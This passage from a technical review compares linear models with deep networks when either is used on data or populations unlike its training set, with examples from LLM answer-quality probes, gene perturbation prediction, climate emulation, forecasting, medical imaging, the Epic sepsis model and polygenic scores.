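| Linear, exact solution with a ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The probes tested on a new dataset had been trained on a mixture of other datasets, some of them for the same task, while those tested on a new task had been trained only on different tasks, such as summarising.

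The network and the first linear probe both lost about half their score or more, and they did about equally well on a new task. The two exact solutions did worse everywhere. Overfitting is a plausible reason, though Stacey and colleagues did not test it. Each probe was trained on only 1,800 examples, and hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so an exact solution can easily fit noise. Stopping gradient descent early can limit this.

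After a shift, the hidden states still contain the information that the probes need. Linear probes worked well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each distribution separately. But the relation between the hidden states and answer quality changed, so a boundary learned on one task was in the wrong place for another. This is a concept shift in a linear relation, so a linear probe has no special protection against it.

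Under distribution shift, a simpler signal often did better than any probe. For short answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.57. This signal needs no training data, so it has no training distribution to depart from. The four-layer probe scored 0.63 without a shift but between 0.26 and 0.46 in the four tests with one. For long answers, the probability was useless, scoring −0.01, and the probe fell from 0.32 without a shift to 0.12 or less with one.

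Those scores depend partly on what counts as a good answer. Stacey and colleagues mostly used an automatic check of factual consistency. With another language model as the judge, the same probe kept 71% of its score on short answers after a change of task, compared with 56% under the original check.

The choice of layer mattered more than the choice between a network and a well-trained linear probe. Moving the four-layer probe from a middle layer to the last one lowered its score from 0.58 to 0.52 without distribution shift, but from 0.25 to −0.05 on a new task.

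## In which sciences have linear baselines matched or beaten deep networks on new conditions?

In the clinical and brain-scan comparisons described earlier, deep networks and other flexible models had little advantage over linear ones, but most of those studies tested models on the same population that supplied the training data. Researchers in cell biology, climate science and forecasting have also tested networks against very simple formulas on conditions missing from the training data, and the formulas often did better. A network can do worse in such a comparison because its performance dropped under the new conditions or because it had learned little in the first place.

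### Switching on two genes at once

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA cells make from it, which indicates how active the gene is. Biologists can raise or lower the activity of one gene, called a perturbation, and measure how the expression of the other genes changes. They can't test every combination of genes, so they want to predict the results of the untested ones. Several groups have pretrained large networks, called single-cell foundation models, on data from millions of cells, and some of these groups claim their models can make such predictions.

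Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. In the first task, the data came from a line of cancer cells in which biologists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Their main baseline just adds up the single effects:

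expression with A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression with neither

Expression is on a logarithmic scale here, so if activating A doubles a gene's expression and activating B triples it, the formula predicts roughly a sixfold increase for the pair. It uses no data on pairs.

The error was the distance between predicted and observed expression, √Σ(predicted − observed)², over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive formula. The result was the same for other sets of genes and for Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from unperturbed cells.

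One reason is that the true effects are nearly additive. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for interactions, where a pair's effect on a gene differs from the sum of the single effects by more than noise would explain. They found 5,035 in 124,000 combinations of pair and measured gene, about 4%. A flexible model should be able to predict these interactions, and the additive formula can't. But none of the networks identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change, which in effect flags an interaction wherever the sum of the single effects is large.

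The networks had also learned little about the perturbations. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction for every perturbation, and the predictions of two other networks varied much less than the real data. This may be partly because the networks had only 162 different perturbations to learn from, even though the experiment measured about 110,000 cells.

The comparison has some limits. Three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, and the researchers mostly used default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days for some models. They did ask the networks' developers to check their code.

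### Genes missing from the training perturbations

The second task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that no training example had perturbed. Adding single effects is impossible here, so the researchers used a different linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y holds the expression of every measured gene under every perturbation, and b is each gene's average over the training perturbations. G holds ten numbers for each measured gene, and P holds ten for each perturbed gene. These numbers summarise the main patterns in the training data. Only W, which has 100 weights, still has to be fitted. An even simpler baseline predicts b for every perturbation. On three datasets, no network consistently beat either baseline.

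The linear model also served as a test of what the networks had learned in pretraining, much like a linear probe. With gene descriptions from two of the foundation models, it beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that used only the training data. The only method that consistently outperformed all the others was a linear model whose perturbation descriptions came from a similar experiment on another cell line. Data on other perturbations therefore helped more than data on millions of unperturbed cells.

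### The dispute over metrics

Several replies attribute this to how models are scored. *Needles in the Haystack* points out that a perturbation meaningfully changes only a tiny fraction of genes, so predicting the average is right for most genes but wrong for the ones that matter. According to *Bias-variance analysis*, squared error can even favour a model with no effects over one with the right effects. Suppose a perturbation changes a gene's expression by 0.1, and a model estimates this change with a standard error of 0.2. The model's average squared error is 0.04, while predicting no change gives an error of 0.01.

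Pearson delta has a different problem. If perturbed cells differ from unperturbed ones in the same general way regardless of which gene was perturbed, a model can score well by predicting that difference every time. *Systema* reports that averages capturing this difference performed about as well as three established deep models on ten datasets. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept that such differences raise the averages' scores, but other ways of scoring have drawbacks too. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out every gene that should have stayed the same.

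The most direct reply is *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. It tests 13 metrics on 14 datasets by checking whether each separates a prediction known to be good from an uninformative one. On the metrics that do this well, deep models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and sometimes the additive formula too.

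This reply partly succeeds, because it shows that some deep models capture information specific to each perturbation, which the original metrics could hide. However, always predicting the average is an easy baseline to beat, and the deep models beat the additive formula only in some cases. The results depend on which perturbations are tested as well as on the metric. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* finds that simple baselines come close to solving about 40% of evaluations, while others contain reproducible effects that the baselines miss.

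On one dataset in *The Delta Gap* (2026), predicting the average training effect gave a correlation of 0.267 with the true changes, while GEARS, an established deep model, gave 0.076. Predicting from the most similar training perturbations would have given 0.592, but finding them required knowing the true changes. The training data therefore contained useful information that neither method extracted. These scores are correlations of changes, so the objection to Pearson delta may apply to them too.

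### Cell lines that respond differently

Moving to a new cell line is a larger shift. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compared eleven methods. The most accurate by Pearson delta predicted the average effect of the same perturbation in the training data. Its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the true changes for 59% of test perturbations. A linear model that used gene descriptions from a language model scored 0.515, and the best deep model scored 0.460. The simple methods did well because most effects carry over between cell lines.

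The clearest sign of fragility comes from *OCCAM* (2026), which introduces a new deep model, Occam. On one cell line, HepG2, Occam beat the other trained models and the simple baselines on two of four measures. In another test, with a new cell line, a new laboratory method and no fine-tuning, all five deep models misjudged the general level of expression. Their average absolute errors were 0.142 to 0.200, compared with 0.0137 for a baseline that predicts the average of unperturbed cells. That baseline has an advantage, since its average presumably comes from the new cells and therefore reflects the new method. Even so, errors 10 to 15 times as large suggest that something the networks had learned about expression levels did not transfer to the new conditions.

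*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* tested 13 methods and baselines on 25 datasets and found that none, including the simple ones, consistently generalised across cell types.

### A new emissions pathway

Simulating the effects of one emissions pathway in a full climate model can take weeks, so climate scientists build emulators, which approximate the full model with less computation. ClimateBench, a standard test, provides 753 simulated years from six scenarios for training. An emulator must predict the climate of 2080–2100 under a seventh scenario. This shift is mild because the seventh scenario's emissions pathway lies between those used in training.

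Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, entered an old method called linear pattern scaling. It has two steps:

global warming = w × total CO₂ emitted so far + b

local change = wᵢ × global warming + bᵢ

Here i stands for one of 13,824 grid cells, each with its own two weights. That makes about 27,700 weights, compared with 108 million in ClimaX, a pretrained network that had been the leading emulator. The table shows normalised errors in the predicted 21-year average at each place:

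| Variable | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.0786 | 0.085 | 0.086 |
| Rain and snow | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| Heavy rain and snow | 2.25 | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Difference between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 | 7.00 |

The linear formula had the lowest error on three of the four variables. ClimaX was better at predicting yearly global averages of rain and snow. Compared directly, ClimaX and the linear formula each did better on six of the benchmark's 12 scores.

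Warming is almost proportional to the total CO₂ emitted, which explains the temperature result. Rainfall is less linear, so the formula's success there was surprising. Lütjens and colleagues suspected that noise was the reason. A simulated climate fluctuates from decade to decade even when emissions don't change, and the benchmark averages only three runs per scenario.

To check, they used another climate model with 50 runs per pathway. If the runs are independent, averaging 50 instead of three makes the random fluctuations about a quarter as large. They trained the linear formula and a smaller network on averages of between one and 50 runs, then tested both against the average of all 50. For rainfall, the formula was more accurate with three runs, the two were about equal with six, and the network was more accurate with more. With all 50, the network's error was 0.0748 millimetres a day,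 compared with 0.0785 for the formula. For temperature, the formula was more accurate at every number of runs, and with all 50 its error was 0.099°C, compared with 0.135°C for the network.

The network's poor rainfall predictions therefore came from overfitting. It fit slow random fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions, and it did better on the same new pathway once the training data were cleaner. Lin and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a curve fails to hold under new conditions. Here the curve did hold, but three runs were too few to learn it.

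The deep emulator beat the linear baseline for rainfall, but only by about 5%. The researchers also stopped training it when its test error stopped improving, which nobody could do when predicting an unknown future. For temperature, the emulator did not beat the linear baseline.

### Forecasting hundreds of steps ahead

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison in forecasting, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared linear models with five transformers designed to predict long stretches of a time series, such as hourly electricity use, on nine datasets. The test conditions were new only because the test data came from later in the same series.

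In the linear models, each future value is a weighted sum of the last 336 values. One version, NLinear, first subtracts the most recent value and adds it back at the end:

forecast = last value + W × (past values − last value)

If the whole series moves up by 10 after training, the forecast moves up by 10 too. The formula thus has built-in protection against a change of level. The table gives the mean squared errors for forecasts of 720 steps, with FEDformer, generally the strongest of the transformers:

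| Data | NLinear | FEDformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.210 | 0.246 | 1.647 |
| Road traffic | 0.464 | 0.626 | 2.811 |
| Weather | 0.338 | 0.403 | 0.465 |
| Exchange rates | 1.033 | 1.195 | 0.823 |

For exchange rates, repeating the last value as the forecast beat every transformer tested at all four forecast lengths. This method is also a linear model, with a weight of 1 on the latest value and 0 on the rest. Zeng and colleagues say the transformers predicted false trends, possibly because they had overfitted sudden changes in the training data.

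Another test suggests that the deep networks had learned little about exchange rates to begin with. Shuffling the past values into a random order raised a plain linear model's average error by 27% but left FEDformer's almost unchanged. A model that ignores the order of past values can't be following a trend. On hourly measurements from electrical equipment, which have clearer daily patterns, shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73%, so it had learned to use the order there.

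The comparison was also uneven, because the transformers saw only 96 past values and the linear models saw more. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths to suit each kind of model, and report that the transformers generally did no better with longer inputs. When the plain linear model also used 96 values, it still clearly beat the transformers on exchange rates. But on the electrical equipment, FEDformer was slightly better at every forecast length. At the shortest, its error was 0.376, compared with 0.400 for the linear model.

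Better deep models soon followed. *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (2023) introduced a different type of network and reported higher accuracy than NLinear-style models on long forecasts, with fewer parameters. Linear methods also developed, and *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) describes DLinear and NLinear, two of Zeng and colleagues' models, as widely used baselines. The original result therefore counts against the transformers of 2019 to 2022, but it is weak evidence about deep forecasting in general and no evidence about the networks of 2026.

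### Day and night temperatures

The last row of the climate table is a case of the opposite kind. The gap between day and night temperatures depends strongly on aerosols, small particles in the air that come partly from burning fuel. On the new pathway, ClimaX predicted this gap much better than the linear formula. ClimateBench's total score adds the error in local averages to five times the error in yearly global averages:

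| Method | Local error | Global error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimaX | 6.69 | 0.81 | 10.7 |
| Linear pattern scaling | 8.02 | 2.15 | 18.8 |
| Random forest | 9.20 | 2.65 | 22.5 |
| Scatter between the three target runs | 2.51 | 1.49 | 9.97 |

ClimaX's total error was close to the scatter between runs of the climate model itself, while the error of the linear formula, pattern scaling, was almost twice as large. Pattern scaling uses only total CO₂ as input, so it can't account for separate changes in aerosol emissions. ClimaX received maps of those emissions. Some of its advantage must come from this extra information, and a linear model given the same maps might have done better than pattern scaling.

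The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set offers a fairer comparison because both kinds of model can take the same pixels as input. The best network was still far more accurate than the linear model on this test set.

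## What happens when a predictor is used on a population unlike its training set?

Medical researchers often test a finished model on patients from a hospital, country or period not included in its training data. They call this external validation. Both deep networks and linear models have failed such tests.

### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran an early and influential test. They trained a standard image network, already pretrained on ImageNet, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUC on images that played no part in training:

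| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on NIH images scored 0.055 lower on Mount Sinai images, and the network trained on Mount Sinai images scored 0.085 lower on NIH images. Both also scored lower on Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so these smaller drops could be due to chance.

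The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but on each hospital's images separately it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's images. The high combined AUC came largely from a difference in how common pneumonia was, since 34.2% of Mount Sinai images had the label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, so in nearly three quarters of the pairs the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861.

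A network can easily use the hospital as a spurious cue. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana therefore overstates how much skill the network lost. It scored higher there than either single-hospital network, although the small number of cases makes that ranking uncertain.

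To test whether the cue did harm, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
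| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new patients from the two hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it did on patients in Indiana. The decline in Indiana is less certain than the improvement at the training hospitals, because the confidence intervals for Indiana are wide and overlap. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, since the network did well on new patients from the training hospitals. Logistic regression with the hospital as an input could rely on the same link between hospital and diagnosis.

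Building a separate model for each hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, because the departments used different machines. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Performance can also fall within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a deep network that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original data, collected from February 2020 to February 2021, but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that ran to January 2022. The two periods overlap, so time alone may not explain the drop. As one check, the researchers split the original data in 200 different ways, because a single lucky split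 can make a model look better than it is.

### The argument for a "transferability crisis"

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, argue that we should expect such failures. One of their examples is a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife-camera images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images like its training data, but its accuracy on other datasets from the same region was as low as about 36%.

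O'Shea-Wheller and Murray point out that using a test score to claim that a model will work elsewhere assumes that images elsewhere vary in the same way as the test images. This is almost never true for an open-ended task. An animal can appear at any distance and angle, against any background and among any other species, and no test set can cover all the combinations. A model's score may therefore be unrelated to its accuracy in use, or even inversely related to it. They conclude that most measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks.

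They want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend online tools that let people try a model on their own labelled images. They think that, for now, the only true test of a model for a particular use is to try it on data from that use.

Distribution shift gives more reason to doubt a test score as a forecast of accuracy on another population than as a way to choose between models. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, the models that scored best before a shift in the images were usually also the best after it, though less reliably on photos from wildlife cameras.

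The article is about machine vision, but its central argument also applies to models without many layers. A test set for logistic regression, for example, is just as limited.

### A sepsis alarm based on logistic regression

Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of a model that warns hospital staff which patients may develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this version was a penalised logistic regression. *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, in Healthcare Innovation, reports that it was trained on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between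 2013 and 2015.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had claimed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all hospitalisations.

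Part of the gap comes from the developer and the validators defining sepsis differently, not from the change of hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

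The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions partly reflected doctors' existing suspicions of infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was no more accurate than a coin toss in a later test that used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment.

A sepsis model that relies on antibiotic orders can pass external validation, because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk for deep networks. A network meant to detect a collapsed lung may instead detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. Such a network could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated.

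The model's results also differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The coefficients were the same everywhere, so a linear model that is useful in one place can be useless in another. Some of this range probably reflects differences in how the studies defined sepsis and timed the predictions.

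Epic's first version was a logistic regression, and its second is a tree ensemble. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on 227,091 patient encounters at the same four health systems. The tree ensemble was more accurate at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the logistic regression.

The study can't show how much of the improvement came from using trees, the more flexible model, and neither version is a deep network. Each health system had tuned the new version on its own past patients before using it, and Epic had trained it on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to score both versions.

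### Genetic scores and distance from the training sample

A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a trait or disease. It is a linear model with a very large number of inputs:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_M x_M

Each x is the number of copies of a genetic variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is a weight estimated from the training sample.

In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British volunteers in UK Biobank and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training sample instead of sorting people into ancestry groups.

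They also estimated how accurately each score captures the genetic part of a trait for one individual. If every variant has a small effect, and x holds the person's variants on a standardised scale, the accuracy is

1 − (σ_e²/σ_β²) × [(x·v₁)²/λ₁ + (x·v₂)²/λ₂ + …] / (x·x)

Each v is a direction in which the training volunteers differ genetically, and its λ measures how much they differ in that direction. σ_e² is the non-genetic variance of the trait, and σ_β² is the variance of the variants' effects. The score is unreliable for a person who is unusual in a direction where the volunteers hardly differed, because λ is small in that direction. The covariate-shift formula of Tripuraneni and colleagues describes the same problem.

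The average correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.95 across the 84 traits. Even among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. For height, estimated accuracy was 0.71 in both the closest tenth of Hispanic patients and the most distant tenth of European Americans.

These estimates assume that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so they are upper limits. They also come from a model in which distance lowers accuracy, but the measured correlation between the score and people's actual height also fell steadily with distance. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) measured how well scores predicted whether people had started smoking. Accuracy again fell with distance. The correlation between accuracy and distance was −0.96 for the score trained on people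 of European ancestry, but only −0.33 for the one trained on people of African ancestry.

Much of the loss arises because scores often rely on markers, which are variants that have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with one that does. Suppose a marker's correlation with the causal variant is 0.9 in the training population and 0.3 in another, and both variants have variance 1. The marker's best weight is then 0.9 times the causal effect in the first population and 0.3 times that effect in the second. In the second population, keeping the old weight gives a squared error of 1.27, in units of the squared effect, while leaving the marker out gives an error of 1. The new correlation is a third of the old one, which is below the threshold of one half that Nguyen and colleagues derived for concept shift.

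Polygenic scores based on European data are less accurate in people of African ancestry. In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimated that differences in how common genetic variants are, and in the correlations between them, explained 70% to 80% of this loss of accuracy for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes.

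Deep networks might outperform linear models by learning how genes interact. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (Kelemen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 28 traits in UK Biobank. The median network performed 93% as well as the linear baseline with genetic data alone, and 95% as well when both models also had environmental data.

Non-linearity helped the networks slightly. They outperformed identical networks without the non-linear steps by a median of 7% and 4% on the two kinds of input. But non-linear networks had a 3.7% advantage even on simulated traits with no gene interactions, probably because they exploited correlations between neighbouring variants. Those correlations differ between populations, so such an advantage might not transfer. Kelemen and colleagues adjusted the inputs in the real data to limit this effect. All their participants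 had European ancestry, so their results don't show how either kind of model performs in other populations.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) report in *Stacked neural network for predicting polygenic risk score* that a combination of several networks beat standard polygenic risk scores, and they extended their analysis from UK Biobank to a Korean cohort. They all work for Genoplan, a genetics company, so an independent test would be more convincing.

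### Which patients will respond to antipsychotics?

A model that predicted how well a drug would work for someone with schizophrenia could spare patients weeks of ineffective treatment. In *Why Validation Matters*, Chekroud (2018) set out to test such models across five antipsychotic trials with 1,511 patients in total. The models used elastic net regression, a linear method with ridge and LASSO penalties. They took 125 measurements from the start of treatment, including symptom scales, vital signs and blood tests, and predicted whether symptoms would fall by at least 25% after four weeks. In 2024, Chekroud and colleagues reported in *Science* that models for predicting response to schizophrenia treatment failed in other trials.

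A model trained on one clinical trial may fail on another because the patients, drugs or ways of rating symptoms differ, but also because it overfitted. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) found that 384 training patients were enough for predictions to generalise when the model used 33 informative inputs. With many uninformative inputs added, even 1,414 patients were not enough. Of the 14 earlier machine-learning studies of schizophrenia in a review the paper cites, nine had fewer than 500 participants.

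Some models that predict treatment response have transferred to a new group of patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) trained models on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in their first episode of psychosis, then tested each group's models on the other group. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission was 62% to 69% within the same group and 64% to 66% on the other group. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for patients who reach remission and those who don't, so guessing scores 50%. The models lost little accuracy on the other group, but they were not very accurate to begin with.

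### Good ranking with the wrong probabilities

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, while calibration measures whether its probabilities are right. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. When a model is used on a new population, it can do as well as before on one of these measures and worse on the other.

The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, a conventional statistical score from Britain, estimates the risk of death after non-cardiac surgery. Libnanews reports that a team in New Zealand tested it in 2019 on 360,140 patients there. The score ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUC of 0.906, but the probabilities it gave were not accurate enough for that population.

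A risk score can rank patients correctly at a new hospital and still give them the wrong risks. Suppose it predicts risks of 2%, 10% and 40% for three groups of patients whose true risks there are 1%, 5% and 20%. The groups are still in the right order, but every predicted risk is twice the true one. A rule such as "send anyone above 8% to intensive care" would then wrongly include the middle group, whose true risk is only 5%.

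Label shift can make predicted risks inaccurate without changing how patients are ranked, because it changes every patient's odds by the same factor. If the pneumonia rate fell from Mount Sinai's 34.2% to NIH's 1.2% in this way, a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to a true risk of about 2%.

Zech and colleagues found large errors in the probabilities their deep networks predicted at new hospitals. They plotted observed rates against predicted risks, where a slope of 1 means that the two rise by the same amount. When they moved the Mount Sinai network to NIH, the slope was 0.047, so a 20-percentage-point increase in predicted risk went with an increase of only about 1 point in the observed rate. When they moved the NIH network to Mount Sinai, the slope was 10.4. The AUCs for these two moves were 0.717 and 0.695, but AUC does not measure how far predicted probabilities are from observed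 rates.

Conventional clinical formulas have similar problems. Ding and colleagues cite a widely used formula that overestimates cardiovascular risk for people of non-European ancestry. They also cite a breast cancer model, developed on women of European ancestry in the United States, that overestimated risk in older Korean women.

A polygenic score can even change in the opposite direction from the trait it predicts. As genetic distance from the British training sample increased, scores for neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, rose slightly, while actual counts fell slightly. One reason is that the score omits a variant that strongly affects neutrophil counts in people of African ancestry, because the variant is so rare in the British sample.

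A linear model's stated uncertainty can partly show when its prediction is less reliable for a particular person. In Ding and colleagues' simulations, each person's score came with a range that should contain their true genetic value 90% of the time. The range contained it 89.7% of the time for the people closest to the training sample and 82.4% of the time for those furthest away. The range was 1.8 times as wide for the distant group, so most of the lost accuracy showed up as stated uncertainty. The simulations assumed that genetic variants have the same effects in everyone, which may not be true for real traits.

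Even a locally tuned model may need a different threshold at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's newer model, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Hospitals can often correct a model's probabilities by recalibrating it, but they need local outcome data.

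### Few studies move both kinds of model

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from psychiatric genetics. *Deep learning-based polygenic scores enhance generalizability of psychiatric disorders prediction* (2025) compared a deep network with a linear model for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism, bipolar disorder, depression and schizophrenia. Both models used individual genetic data and performed about equally well on the original sample. On a separate replication set, the network did better for ADHD, autism and depression, by an average of 0.026 in AUC.

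We would expect the opposite if deep networks were generally more fragile. But the advantage is small and appears in only three of the five disorders, and a replication set need not come from a very different population. When the researchers combined these scores with other genetic scores and family history, deep learning had no consistent advantage over logistic models.

None of the other cases compares a deep network and a linear model on the same change of population. Epic's logistic regression scored 0.13 to 0.20 lower in Michigan than its developer had claimed, while the single-hospital X-ray networks lost at most 0.085. This difference doesn't show that logistic regression is more fragile, because the sepsis figure includes a change in the definition of the disease, and predicting sepsis from hospital records is a different task from finding pneumonia on an X-ray. Epic's result does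 show that using a linear model doesn't guarantee good performance at a new hospital.

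## How can a predictor be checked and adapted before it is used on a new population?

Before adopting a predictor, a hospital needs to know how well the predictor will work on the hospital's own patients. A random split of the developer's data can't show this, because patients from the same hospitals and years end up in both the training set and the test set. Any cue that predicts the outcome throughout the developer's data raises the test score, even if it fails elsewhere. In the X-ray experiments of Zech and colleagues, the hospital where an X-ray was taken was such a cue.

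### Holding out whole hospitals

A better test leaves out entire hospitals. With data from five hospitals, developers train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test set once. They then build the final model from all five. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single geographical split because it uses all the data and shows how performance varies from place to place. Developers can also apply the procedure to regions, or imitate future use by training on earlier years and testing on later ones.

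Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how far random splits mislead. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained models to recognise 17 diagnoses and rhythms. For each source in turn, they trained on the other four and estimated the AUC in two ways, by random splits and by holding out one of those four at a time. They then measured the actual AUC on the fifth source. The table gives the average error of each estimate, where a positive number means that it was too high:

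| Model | Random splits | Whole sources held out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Transformer | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Logistic regression | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost | +0.07 | 0.00 |

Holding out sources removed nearly all of the average error, but a single estimate could still be far off, especially for the residual network. Some of the overestimate may instead have come from patient overlap, because most of the data had no patient identifiers and a random split could put recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets.

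The errors don't distinguish deep networks from linear models. The table averages the AUCs of the separate diagnoses, but when Leinonen and colleagues pooled all diagnoses into one AUC, random splits overestimated it most for logistic regression, by 0.18. Both networks had higher AUCs than logistic regression on every held-out source. The networks had more information, though, because the logistic regression used only age, sex and 20 measurements from one of the ECG's 12 leads.

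A model's performance can drop substantially at a new hospital even when the hospitals are similar. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports an average AUC of 0.770 in internal validation and 0.684 when each of seven hospitals was held out in turn. All seven were in one Chinese province and followed the same surveillance protocol. By contrast, *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* reports that a logistic model's AUC fell from 0.769 on its training patients to 0.753 when each of four hospitals was held out. The tasks differ, so we can't infer from these figures which type of model transfers better.

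*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out that testing a model on held-out centres does not guarantee that it will work in a care setting or population that none of the centres represents.

### How much of each added gain survives?

Lin and colleagues recommend testing a ladder of models in which each step adds some complexity. The first model predicts the average for everyone and the second is linear. Later ones add smooth curves, then a few interactions, and the most flexible come last. At each step, developers compare the gain on new patients from the training hospitals with the gain at a held-out hospital. Take these invented AUCs:

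| Model | Training hospitals | Held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Linear plus smooth curves | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Deep network | 0.82 | 0.73 |

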